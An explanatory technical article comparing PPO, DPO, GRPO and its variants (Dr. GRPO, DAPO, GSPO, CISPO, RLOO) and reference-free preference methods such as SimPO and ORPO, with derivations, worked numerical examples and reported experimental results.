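# GRPO and Reference-Free Preference Optimisation: What They Change and What the Evidence Shows

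## What PPO and DPO need, and what the newer methods remove

Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) and reference-free preference optimisation are methods for training a language model further after its general training on text. GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a variant of Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm that OpenAI used for its early instruction-following models. Reference-free methods such as SimPO and ORPO are alternatives to Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on people's choices between answers. PPO and DPO both need neural networks besides the one being trained, and each newer method removes one of them. GRPO removes the network that PPO uses to predict rewards, while SimPO and ORPO remove DPO's frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training.

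The model being trained is called the *policy* because it defines a probability distribution over answers. We write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

### From preference pairs to a reward

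A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a mark on the one that a person, or another model standing in for a person, preferred. Such judgements are often easier to collect than model answers written by experts, but they give only an order, and reinforcement learning works with numbers. The Bradley-Terry model supplies the link. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the difference between two scores fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other:

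$$\Pr(\text{people prefer } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, people choose each one half the time. They choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when it leads by one point and 88% of the time when it leads by two.

To estimate the scores, developers train a *reward model*, a network that reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a score $r(x,y)$. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. This raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that labellers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and each ranking yielded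 6 to 36 pairs.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no predicted preference. DPO depends on this property. Because each answer gets a single score, the formula cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that real preferences do contain cycles, since different qualities can decide different comparisons. The formula also handles disagreement between people poorly. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry model can only treat a split vote as a sign that two answers are close in quality.

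### The objective that PPO and DPO share

A reward model is reliable only on answers that resemble the ones it learned from, so a policy that maximises its score without restraint will wander off to where the scores mean little. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning on good example answers:

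$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy favours answers that the reference policy rarely gives. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that the penalty preserves variety by stopping the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

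This objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Putting the reward and the penalty under one logarithm turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

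The best policy is the reference policy with its probabilities reweighted by reward. If one answer scores a point higher than another, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds in its favour by $e^{1/\beta}$. That factor is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$, so the result is very sensitive to small changes in $\beta$. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward.

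Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. PPO approximates $\pi^*$ by sampling answers and updating the model based on their rewards. DPO rearranges the algebra so that $Z(x)$ cancels.

### PPO's four models

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of PPO on simulated robots and video games. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, PPO uses four networks when applied to language models. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the frozen reference policy supplies the KL penalty. The *value model*, also called the critic, predicts from a partly written answer how much reward to expect.

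For InstructGPT, OpenAI trained policies of up to 175 billion parameters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, and started the value model from the reward model's weights. Training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it a worse starting point for the value model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) likewise describes a value model that typically has the reward model's architecture but can score an unfinished answer at any token. PPO trains the policy and the value model, while the reward model and the reference model stay frozen. A network in training uses more memory than a frozen one of the same size, because its gradients and the optimiser's running averages must also be stored. Of the two networks that the newer methods remove, the value model therefore uses more memory for its size.

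In each round of PPO, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each finished answer, and PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward token by token. The value model predicts the reward at every token. The algorithm uses the rewards and predictions to compute an *advantage* for each token, which measures how much better the result was than the policy's average from that point. Suppose the value model predicts a reward of 0.6 halfway through an answer and the finished answer receives 1. In the simplest version of the calculation, the next token gets an advantage of +0.4, and PPO makes it more likely. If the answer had received 0.5, the advantage would have been −0.1 and PPO would have made the token less likely, even though the reward was positive. Subtracting a prediction made before the token makes the updates less noisy without changing their average.

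PPO then takes several gradient steps on the same batch. After the first of these, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers, and the algorithm keeps track of the change with a probability ratio for each token $a_t$, given the text $s_t$ before it:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is easy to confuse with the reference policy. It is the policy at the moment of sampling, it changes with every round, and it need not stay in memory as a separate network, because PPO can record its token probabilities when it samples. With $\hat A_t$ for the estimated advantage, PPO maximises the average over tokens of

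$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)$$

where clipping replaces any ratio outside the interval by the nearest end of it. Take $\epsilon = 0.2$, the value that Schulman and colleagues suggested, and a token with an advantage of +1. Once its ratio passes 1.2, the expression stays at 1.2 and gives no reason to raise the probability further. For a token with an advantage of −1, the expression goes flat once the ratio falls below 0.8. If the ratio of that bad token has instead risen to 1.5, the minimum picks the unclipped −1.5 and the gradient still pushes the probability back down. The asymmetry is deliberate: clipping ignores a change only when the change would improve the objective.

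Clipping made a large difference on the seven simulated robotics tasks in the original PPO paper, where scores were scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best variant with a KL penalty towards the old policy averaged 0.74, and training with neither averaged −0.39. However, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses that clipping limits the incentive to move but does not bound the ratio or the KL divergence. All tokens share the same weights, so updates for other tokens can push a clipped token's ratio further. The old policy also changes during training, so the reference policy is needed to guard against slow drift over many rounds, which clipping does not prevent.

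### Bootstrapping and the parameter λ

Using the final reward to judge every token is honest but noisy, because a token early in a long answer gets credit or blame for everything that happened after it. The alternative is *bootstrapping*: stop a few tokens later and let the value model's prediction stand in for the rest. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, worked out the usual way of mixing the two. It starts from the one-step error

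$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, $V$ is the value model's prediction, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, which the example below sets to 1. The advantage adds up this error and the later ones with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose a three-token answer earns a reward of 1 at the end, and the value model predicts 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4 just before the three tokens. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, and each token's advantage is the final reward minus the prediction before it: 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6. At $\lambda = 0$ each token's advantage is the next prediction, or the final reward for the last token, minus the prediction before it. This gives 0.3, −0.4 and 0.6. The second token's negative advantage reflects a mistake from which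 the answer later recovered if the predictions are right, but it wrongly discourages a good token if they are wrong. At $\lambda = 1$ that token's advantage is positive in either case.

That second possibility is *bias*, an error that, unlike noise, does not shrink as more samples are averaged. A $\lambda$ below 1 introduces bias only when the value model is inaccurate, but the value model is still being trained.

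*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 0.95 as a common starting value for $\lambda$. The sum above is a weighted average of estimates that look different numbers of tokens ahead, and only the estimate that reaches the end of the answer relies on the full observed outcome. At $\lambda = 0.95$, that estimate gets 0.6% of the weight in the first token's advantage for a 100-token answer. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) therefore raises $\lambda$ with the answer's length $H$, using $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha H)$. For long answers, the weight of the full outcome then never falls below about 14% at $\alpha = 0.5$, or 51% at $\alpha = 1.5$, so a larger $\alpha$ means less bootstrapping. GRPO has no value model to bootstrap from, since its baseline is the average reward of several answers to the same prompt.

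### How DPO does without a reward model

DPO starts from the optimum $\pi^*$ and reads the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is again $Z(x)$. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Now put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, and let the fraction $u(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ stand for how many times likelier the answer $y$ is under the policy than under the reference policy. The reward model's loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

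$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log u(y_w) - \beta \log u(y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the preference pairs. The quantity $\beta \log u(y)$ now does the work of a reward, so a separate reward model has nothing left to do. With no reward to chase by trial and error, the value model goes too.

DPO still needs the reference policy because it is the denominator of both fractions. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so both fractions are 1 and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, however likely its answers were initially. The loss then falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one relative to where each started. Because the loss depends only on this gap, it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. The gradient gives more weight to pairs that the implied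 reward still ranks incorrectly, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model's output to degenerate.

The published DPO code takes the reference policy's log-probabilities as plain numbers. Neither the reference policy nor the preference pairs change during training, so a developer can compute those numbers once, store them, and unload the network. DPO still needs the reference policy, but how much memory a method saves by dropping it depends on how a given DPO implementation handles it.

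DPO is also less closely tied to the KL-penalised objective than the algebra suggests. The derivation describes the policy at the optimum. As Raheja and Pochhi note, the loss does not enforce the KL constraint during training, whereas PPO penalises drift from the reference model at every step.

### Where the answers and the rewards come from

PPO trains *on-policy*, using answers sampled from the current policy or from a version a few gradient steps older, with the probability ratio correcting for the difference. DPO trains *offline*, on pairs that are collected beforehand and stay fixed as the policy changes. The pairs may come from an earlier stage of the same model, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend. When the model behind a public dataset is unavailable, they first fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred answers to bring it closer to the data.

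On-policy training needs extra computing time to generate fresh answers. According to *GRPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for its GRPO implementation, generation is often the main bottleneck in such methods. But the policy gets feedback on the answers it currently tends to give, including ones that no earlier dataset contains.

The source of the reward is a separate choice from the algorithm. For some tasks, a program can replace the reward model by checking the answer, either by comparing a calculation's result with the known one or by running tests on code. This is called a *verifiable reward*. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training that gives a fixed reward to an answer that passes the check and zero to one that fails, and it used PPO. GRPO has since become the usual algorithm for this training, and *Reinforcement Learning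 for Large Model* (2025), a survey, found it in most such systems. But GRPO does not require verifiable rewards and can equally take its scores from a reward model trained on human preferences. A good GRPO result on mathematics problems is therefore evidence about the algorithm combined with a reliable reward, and it may not carry over to preference data, where the reward is an estimate.

### Which models each method holds

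GRPO removes PPO's value model, while the reference-free losses remove DPO's reference policy. As first published, GRPO kept a reference policy and a KL penalty towards it, so it was not reference-free. Hugging Face now sets the penalty to zero by default and calls leaving it out common practice. With that setting and a verifiable reward, a GRPO run needs only one network, the policy.

Like DPO, SimPO and ORPO use no value model, but they also remove the reference policy. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) lists the memory and computation that the reference policy requires among its reasons for dropping it. *ORPO* (2024) merges preference training with supervised fine-tuning. Both methods still learn offline from preference pairs.

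| Method | Policy | Reference policy | Reward model | Value model | Samples answers during training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | trained | frozen | frozen, or a check in its place | trained | yes |
| DPO | trained | frozen; its outputs can be stored in advance | none | none | no |
| GRPO | trained | frozen in the original form; now often left out | frozen, or a check in its place | none | yes, several per prompt |
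| SimPO | trained | none | none | none | no |
| ORPO | trained | none | none | none | no |

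## How GRPO replaces the value model with a group of answers

GRPO replaces PPO's value model by sampling several answers to each prompt from the policy and using their average reward as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the DeepSeek paper that introduced GRPO, gives two reasons for the change. A value model is typically about as large as the policy and requires similarly large amounts of memory and computation. It is also hard to train for language, because the reward model usually gives a score only at the end of an answer, and the value model must learn to make accurate predictions at every token from that one score.

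### The algorithm step by step

A round of GRPO begins with a batch of prompts. For each prompt, the policy samples a group of $G$ answers, and a reward model or an automatic check gives each answer $y_i$ a reward $r_i$. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\text{std}(r)}, \qquad \bar{r} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

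Every token of the answer receives this same advantage. For each token, GRPO then takes PPO's clipped expression and subtracts a penalty. It maximises the average of the result, taken first over the $|y_i|$ tokens of each answer and then over the group:

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, d_{i,t}$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is PPO's probability ratio for token $t$ of answer $i$. The last term is the KL penalty. PPO subtracts this penalty from the reward, but GRPO puts it straight into the loss, so the advantages depend on the rewards alone. If $q$ is the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one, the penalty is

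$$d_{i,t} = q - \log q - 1$$

This penalty is zero when the two models give a token the same probability and positive otherwise. It is 0.19 for a token that the policy has made twice as likely and 0.31 for one it has made half as likely. The plain logarithm $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ would give the second token a negative penalty, although both formulas have the same average over the policy's own answers.

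DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 answers per question and $\beta = 0.04$. It made only one update after each round of sampling, so the policy being updated was still the one that wrote the answers. Every ratio was therefore 1, and clipping had no effect. Several faults that researchers later found in GRPO's clipping appear only when a developer makes many updates per round.

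The rewards in this run came from a learned reward model, although DeepSeek had labelled that model's training data by checking answers against a rule. DeepSeek also tried a version that scores each reasoning step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores of all the steps that end at or after it, so the advantage can vary within an answer. This version did better than scoring whole answers in a test on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, but it needs a reward model that can score individual steps. Most later work on GRPO uses one reward per answer.

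### A group of eight answers

Suppose the policy answers a problem eight times, gets it right twice, and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.43 = +1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.43 = -0.58$. GRPO therefore raises the probability of every token in the two right answers and lowers the probability of every token in the other six. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages would be +0.75 and −0.25.

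| Right answers out of 8 | Advantages with the division (right / wrong) | Without the division (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.88 / −0.13 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.50 / −0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.13 / −0.88 |
| 8 | 0 / – | 0 / – |

A rare success gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. When all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so only the KL penalty, if there is one, produces a gradient. The standard deviation is also zero in this case, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.

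Such groups are common on easy and hard problems. A policy that solves a problem 90% of the time gets all eight answers right in 43% of groups, which wastes the computing time spent on those answers. With DeepSeek's 64 answers per question, the figure would be 0.1%, but sampling would take eight times as much computation.

Scores from a reward model behave differently because they take many values and rarely tie. Suppose eight answers of about equal quality get scores between 0.50 and 0.52. Dividing by the standard deviation makes their advantages as large as those in a group whose scores run from 0 to 1, even if the differences are only noise in the reward model. Wei and colleagues note that with continuous rewards the standard deviation can vary between groups by orders of magnitude, so the division can give too much weight to groups that carry little information. This matters for preference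 data, where the reward is nearly always a learned score.

### Memory saved and sampling added

Training with the Adam optimiser and mixed-precision arithmetic is usually estimated to take 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter value model therefore needs about 112 gigabytes before it processes any text. GRPO saves all of this memory and the computation for the value model's predictions and updates, and developers have one fewer network to tune.

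GRPO needs several answers to each prompt, where PPO can work with one, but it doesn't necessarily need more answers in total. In the largest batches that Wei and colleagues used for mathematics, each update used 4,096 answers under either method. PPO used one answer to each of 4,096 prompts, while GRPO used 16 answers to each of 256 prompts. GRPO therefore covers fewer prompts if the total number of answers is fixed, and takes more generation time if the number of prompts is fixed.

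The group mean is also a rougher estimate than a good value model's prediction. If the policy solves a problem a quarter of the time, the mean of eight rewards typically misses the true rate by about 0.15, and the mean of 64 by about 0.05. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that GRPO is asymptotically equivalent to an algorithm with access to the true value function, but groups of 8 or 16 are far from that limit.

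Sampling more answers does not remove another limitation. The group's mean reward estimates how well the policy does from the start of an answer, whereas a value model can revise its prediction partway through. If a proof is marked wrong because of one bad step in ten, GRPO discourages all ten equally. Sound steps also appear in successful answers, where GRPO encourages them, so this tends to correct itself, but only over many samples. The longer the answer, the more tokens share the credit or blame for a single reward.

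### The older leave-one-out baseline

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), proposed by Kool, van Hoof and Welling in 2019, compared answers within a group before GRPO did. It builds on REINFORCE, a much older and simpler algorithm that raises the probability of each sampled output in proportion to its reward. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the mean reward of the *other* answers in its group. It excludes the answer's own reward because subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged if the baseline is independent of the answer being judged. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) states this condition in its derivation of RLOO. GRPO's mean does not meet the condition because it includes the answer's own reward.

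In practice the breach is harmless. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, show that

$$r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j = \frac{G}{G-1}\big(r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)\big)$$

In the group of eight with two right answers, the other seven rewards average 0.14 for a right answer and 0.29 for a wrong one. RLOO's advantages are therefore +0.86 and −0.29, which are 8/7 times GRPO's values of +0.75 and −0.25 before division by the standard deviation. This constant factor has the same effect as a slightly higher learning rate. The two methods' advantages really differ because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which varies from group to group.

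*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, therefore tells readers to expect only slightly cleaner training from RLOO. A small comparison in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) is consistent with this. Across three benchmarks that test finding the right element on a computer screen, RLOO averaged 65.7% and GRPO 65.3%.

RLOO matters here mostly because its main tests used human preferences. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) trained Llama and Pythia models on the Anthropic Helpful & Harmless dialogue data and a set of human judgements of summaries, using a reward model to score the answers. Their version of RLOO treats a whole answer as a single action, does no clipping, and includes the KL penalty in the reward. It beat PPO and DPO on every dataset and model they tried.

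Ahmadian and colleagues also tested which parts of PPO were necessary. Reward rose steadily as they raised $\lambda$ towards 1, where the value model's predictions no longer replace any part of the actual outcome. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch, and removing it made no meaningful difference. They argue that a fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so the unstable updates that PPO is designed to prevent are rare. The study is good evidence that a group baseline can work with a learned reward, but only indirect evidence for GRPO, because it did not test dividing by the standard deviation.

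### Dr. GRPO: taking out the two divisions

Researchers proposed the best-known changes to GRPO in 2025 and tested them on mathematics and programming, where checking an answer can supply the reward. Liu and colleagues objected to both of the divisions in GRPO's calculation.

Suppose two wrong answers in the group of eight have 100 and 1,000 tokens. Both have an advantage of −0.58, but GRPO divides it by the answer's length, so each token of the short answer gets a push of −0.0058 and each token of the long one gets −0.00058. The policy is therefore penalised less per token for a long wrong answer than for a short one. Among right answers, short ones get the stronger push per token. Liu and colleagues found the same division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, some of them older than GRPO, even though PPO's formula does not include it.

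Their other objection is that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that are nearly always or nearly never solved. With eight answers, the division multiplies the advantages by 2.0 when half the answers are right and by 3.0 when only one is. With 64 answers and one success, the factor is 8.1. A lopsided group still moves the policy less than an evenly split one. In the table above, the absolute advantages add up to 5.3 for a group with one right answer and 8 for a group with four. Without the division, the totals are 1.75 and 4, so the division narrows the relative gap but doesn't reverse it. The division also changes what training maximises, from the average success rate to a nonlinear function of it.

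Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", removes both divisions. The advantage becomes $r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$, and a constant such as the maximum answer length replaces $|y_i|$. Liu and colleagues compared it with ordinary GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, on competition mathematics. Answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward began to level off. On five test sets, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. Because Liu and colleagues removed both divisions together, the comparison cannot show how much each removal contributed to the shorter answers.

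Liu and colleagues also suggest that this bias explains part of the growth in answer length in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without a supervised stage first. Their measurements give this mixed support. R1-Zero's wrong answers averaged 8,206 characters and its right ones 4,965, a ratio of 1.65, but the ratio was already 1.67 in the base model before any reinforcement learning. Training made both right and wrong answers several times longer, by about the same factor. They suggest a simpler explanation for the gap between right and wrong answers: harder problems produce both longer answers and more mistakes.

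*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) changed the divisions one at a time on a 1-billion-parameter model learning GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for standard GRPO. This advantage is about the size of the difference between Dr. GRPO's two runs, and 80 training steps left little time for a slow drift in length to matter. Neither experiment shows a clear gain in accuracy. The remaining reasons to use Dr. GRPO are that it produces shorter answers and avoids dividing by the standard deviation, which is risky when scores are continuous.

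### DAPO: clipping, sampling and long answers

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, begins with a failed attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's result. Plain GRPO on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 30% on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 difficult mathematics problems, while DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same base model. One symptom was a collapse in *entropy*, the spread of the policy's choices. The sampled answers in some groups became nearly identical, which makes equal rewards more likely.

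DAPO attributes the collapse to the upper clipping limit. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, training stops raising the probability of a token that starts at 0.01 once it reaches 0.012. A token at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so the limit never restricts it. Likely tokens can therefore become near-certain while unlikely ones rise slowly. DAPO raises the upper limit to 0.28 but keeps the lower one at 0.2, because loosening the lower limit could push the probability of rare tokens to zero. Gains compound over rounds, so a token that reached the upper limit ten times in a row would become about 6 times as likely under the old setting and about 12 times as likely under the new one.

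DAPO handles groups with equal rewards through *dynamic sampling*, which discards every prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong and continues sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that the group's standard deviation links the three methods: GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO leaves it out, and DAPO drops the groups in which it is zero. The extra sampling need not add much time, because the few longest answers often determine how long a round takes. In DAPO's test, training with dynamic sampling reached the same score sooner than training without it.

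DAPO also divides the loss by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token counts equally. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), GRPO weights each token of a five-token answer by 1/5 and each token of a seven-token answer by 1/7. DAPO weights every token in a 17-token group by 1/17, and Dr. GRPO uses the same constant for every group. DAPO also changes how answers that run past the length limit are treated. Marking a sound but unfinished argument as wrong adds noise to the reward, so the researchers first ignored these answers, then replaced the flat penalty with one that grows over the last 4,096 of 20,480 tokens.

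They added the changes one after another and measured the score on AIME 2024 at each stage, averaging over 32 attempts at each problem:

| Change added | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalise excess length gradually | 41 |
| Weight all tokens in the group equally | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 |

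Nine of the 20 points came from the handling of overlong answers, which is a change to the reward and could also be used with PPO. Dynamic sampling added eight points, the new clipping limit two and token weighting one, although the researchers say token weighting also made training more stable. Each row includes all the changes above it, so adding them in a different order could have produced a different gain for each. A single problem is worth 3.3 points on this test, so the smaller gains are weak evidence by themselves.

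### GSPO and CISPO: two views of the probability ratio

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, whose models were used in several of these experiments, reports a more serious failure. GRPO's performance collapsed in long runs on large models, and going back to an earlier checkpoint did not restore it, even with retuned clipping limits or different questions.

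They blame the token-level probability ratio. This ratio corrects for changes in the policy accurately when averaged over many samples, but GRPO has only one sampled token at each position, so each ratio adds noise, which accumulates over a long answer. The problem was worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their subnetworks, called experts. In a 48-layer Qwen3 model, a single update changed about 10% of the experts activated for the same answer, so token probabilities fluctuated. Qwen had previously worked around this by recording which experts were used during sampling and forcing the model to reuse them, which took extra memory and communication.

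Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) keeps GRPO's advantages but uses one ratio for the whole answer:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

GSPO's ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so it stays very close to 1 and needs much tighter clipping limits than GRPO's. Zheng and colleagues set them at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above. If one token in a correct 1,000-token answer becomes twice as likely and the rest do not change, GRPO clips only that token. GSPO's ratio is $2^{1/1000} \approx 1.0007$, which is over the limit, so all 1,000 tokens are left out of the update. In Qwen's experiments, GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO.

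GSPO still learned faster. Starting from a fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, it scored higher than GRPO on AIME 2024 and two programming benchmarks with the same amount of computation. GRPO's limits had been carefully tuned, and it used the expert-replay workaround, which GSPO did not need. Qwen says it then used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models.

The result is stronger than the theory behind it, because the root makes $s_i$ an inexact correction for a whole answer and GSPO also has only one sample of each answer. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested the explanation on the same type of 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It compared a close relative of GSPO with a version that kept the answer-level clipping but dropped the ratio as a weight, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. The benefit therefore seems to come from leaving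 out answers that have drifted too far. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that a single ratio obscures the credit due to individual tokens. This objection has limited force against basic GSPO, because GRPO's token ratios measure how far each token's probability has moved, not whether the token helped.

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reached nearly the opposite diagnosis in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), finding that clipping removed the tokens it most wanted to train. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning, were rare in the base model. The first of the 16 updates on a batch could raise their probability past the clipping limit, and they then contributed nothing to the remaining updates. DAPO's higher limit helped less than MiniMax had hoped.

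Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization (CISPO) limits the ratio without discarding the token. It maximises

$$\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t})\, \hat{A}_i \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

averaged over all tokens in the group, and treats the clipped ratio as a fixed number when computing the gradient. Suppose a token in a right answer has a ratio of 1.5 and the limit is 1.2. GRPO's expression is flat at that point, so the token has no effect on the update. Under CISPO it still pushes the policy, with a weight of 1.2 instead of 1.5. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the textbook to which Lambert's chapter belongs, explains, capping the weights brings in some bias in exchange for less noise.

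MiniMax tested CISPO on the same base model, training data and benchmark as DAPO. CISPO outscored both GRPO and DAPO after equal numbers of steps and matched DAPO's score in half as many steps. Because CISPO borrows dynamic sampling and a length penalty from DAPO, the comparison with DAPO is better evidence of the effect of clipping than the comparison with GRPO.

Qwen thus improved on GRPO by discarding far more tokens, while MiniMax did so by discarding none. These findings can both be true, since the models differed and MiniMax made 16 updates per batch where Qwen made four. Neither team tested its method against the other's. Numerical error may also account for some of the trouble. MiniMax found that its generation and training software gave noticeably different probabilities for the same tokens, which makes the ratio wrong even before the policy changes. This mismatch stopped the reward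 from rising until the team increased the precision of the output layer.

*What Broke & Why* recommends starting with plain GRPO and adding a change only when the problem it fixes appears. It recommends Dr. GRPO's normalisation if answers keep getting longer, dynamic sampling if in more and more groups all the answers get the same reward, and the higher clipping limit if entropy falls early.

### Which variants also drop the reference policy

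DAPO and CISPO have no KL penalty, so they need no reference policy. Liu and colleagues also set $\beta = 0$ throughout their work on Dr. GRPO, although its two corrections would work equally well with a penalty. Zheng and colleagues omit the KL term from their GSPO formulas "for brevity" and do not discuss it, so it is unclear whether GSPO uses a penalty. Ahmadian and colleagues keep the reference policy in RLOO and warn that training on a reward model without the penalty makes a model's text less coherent.

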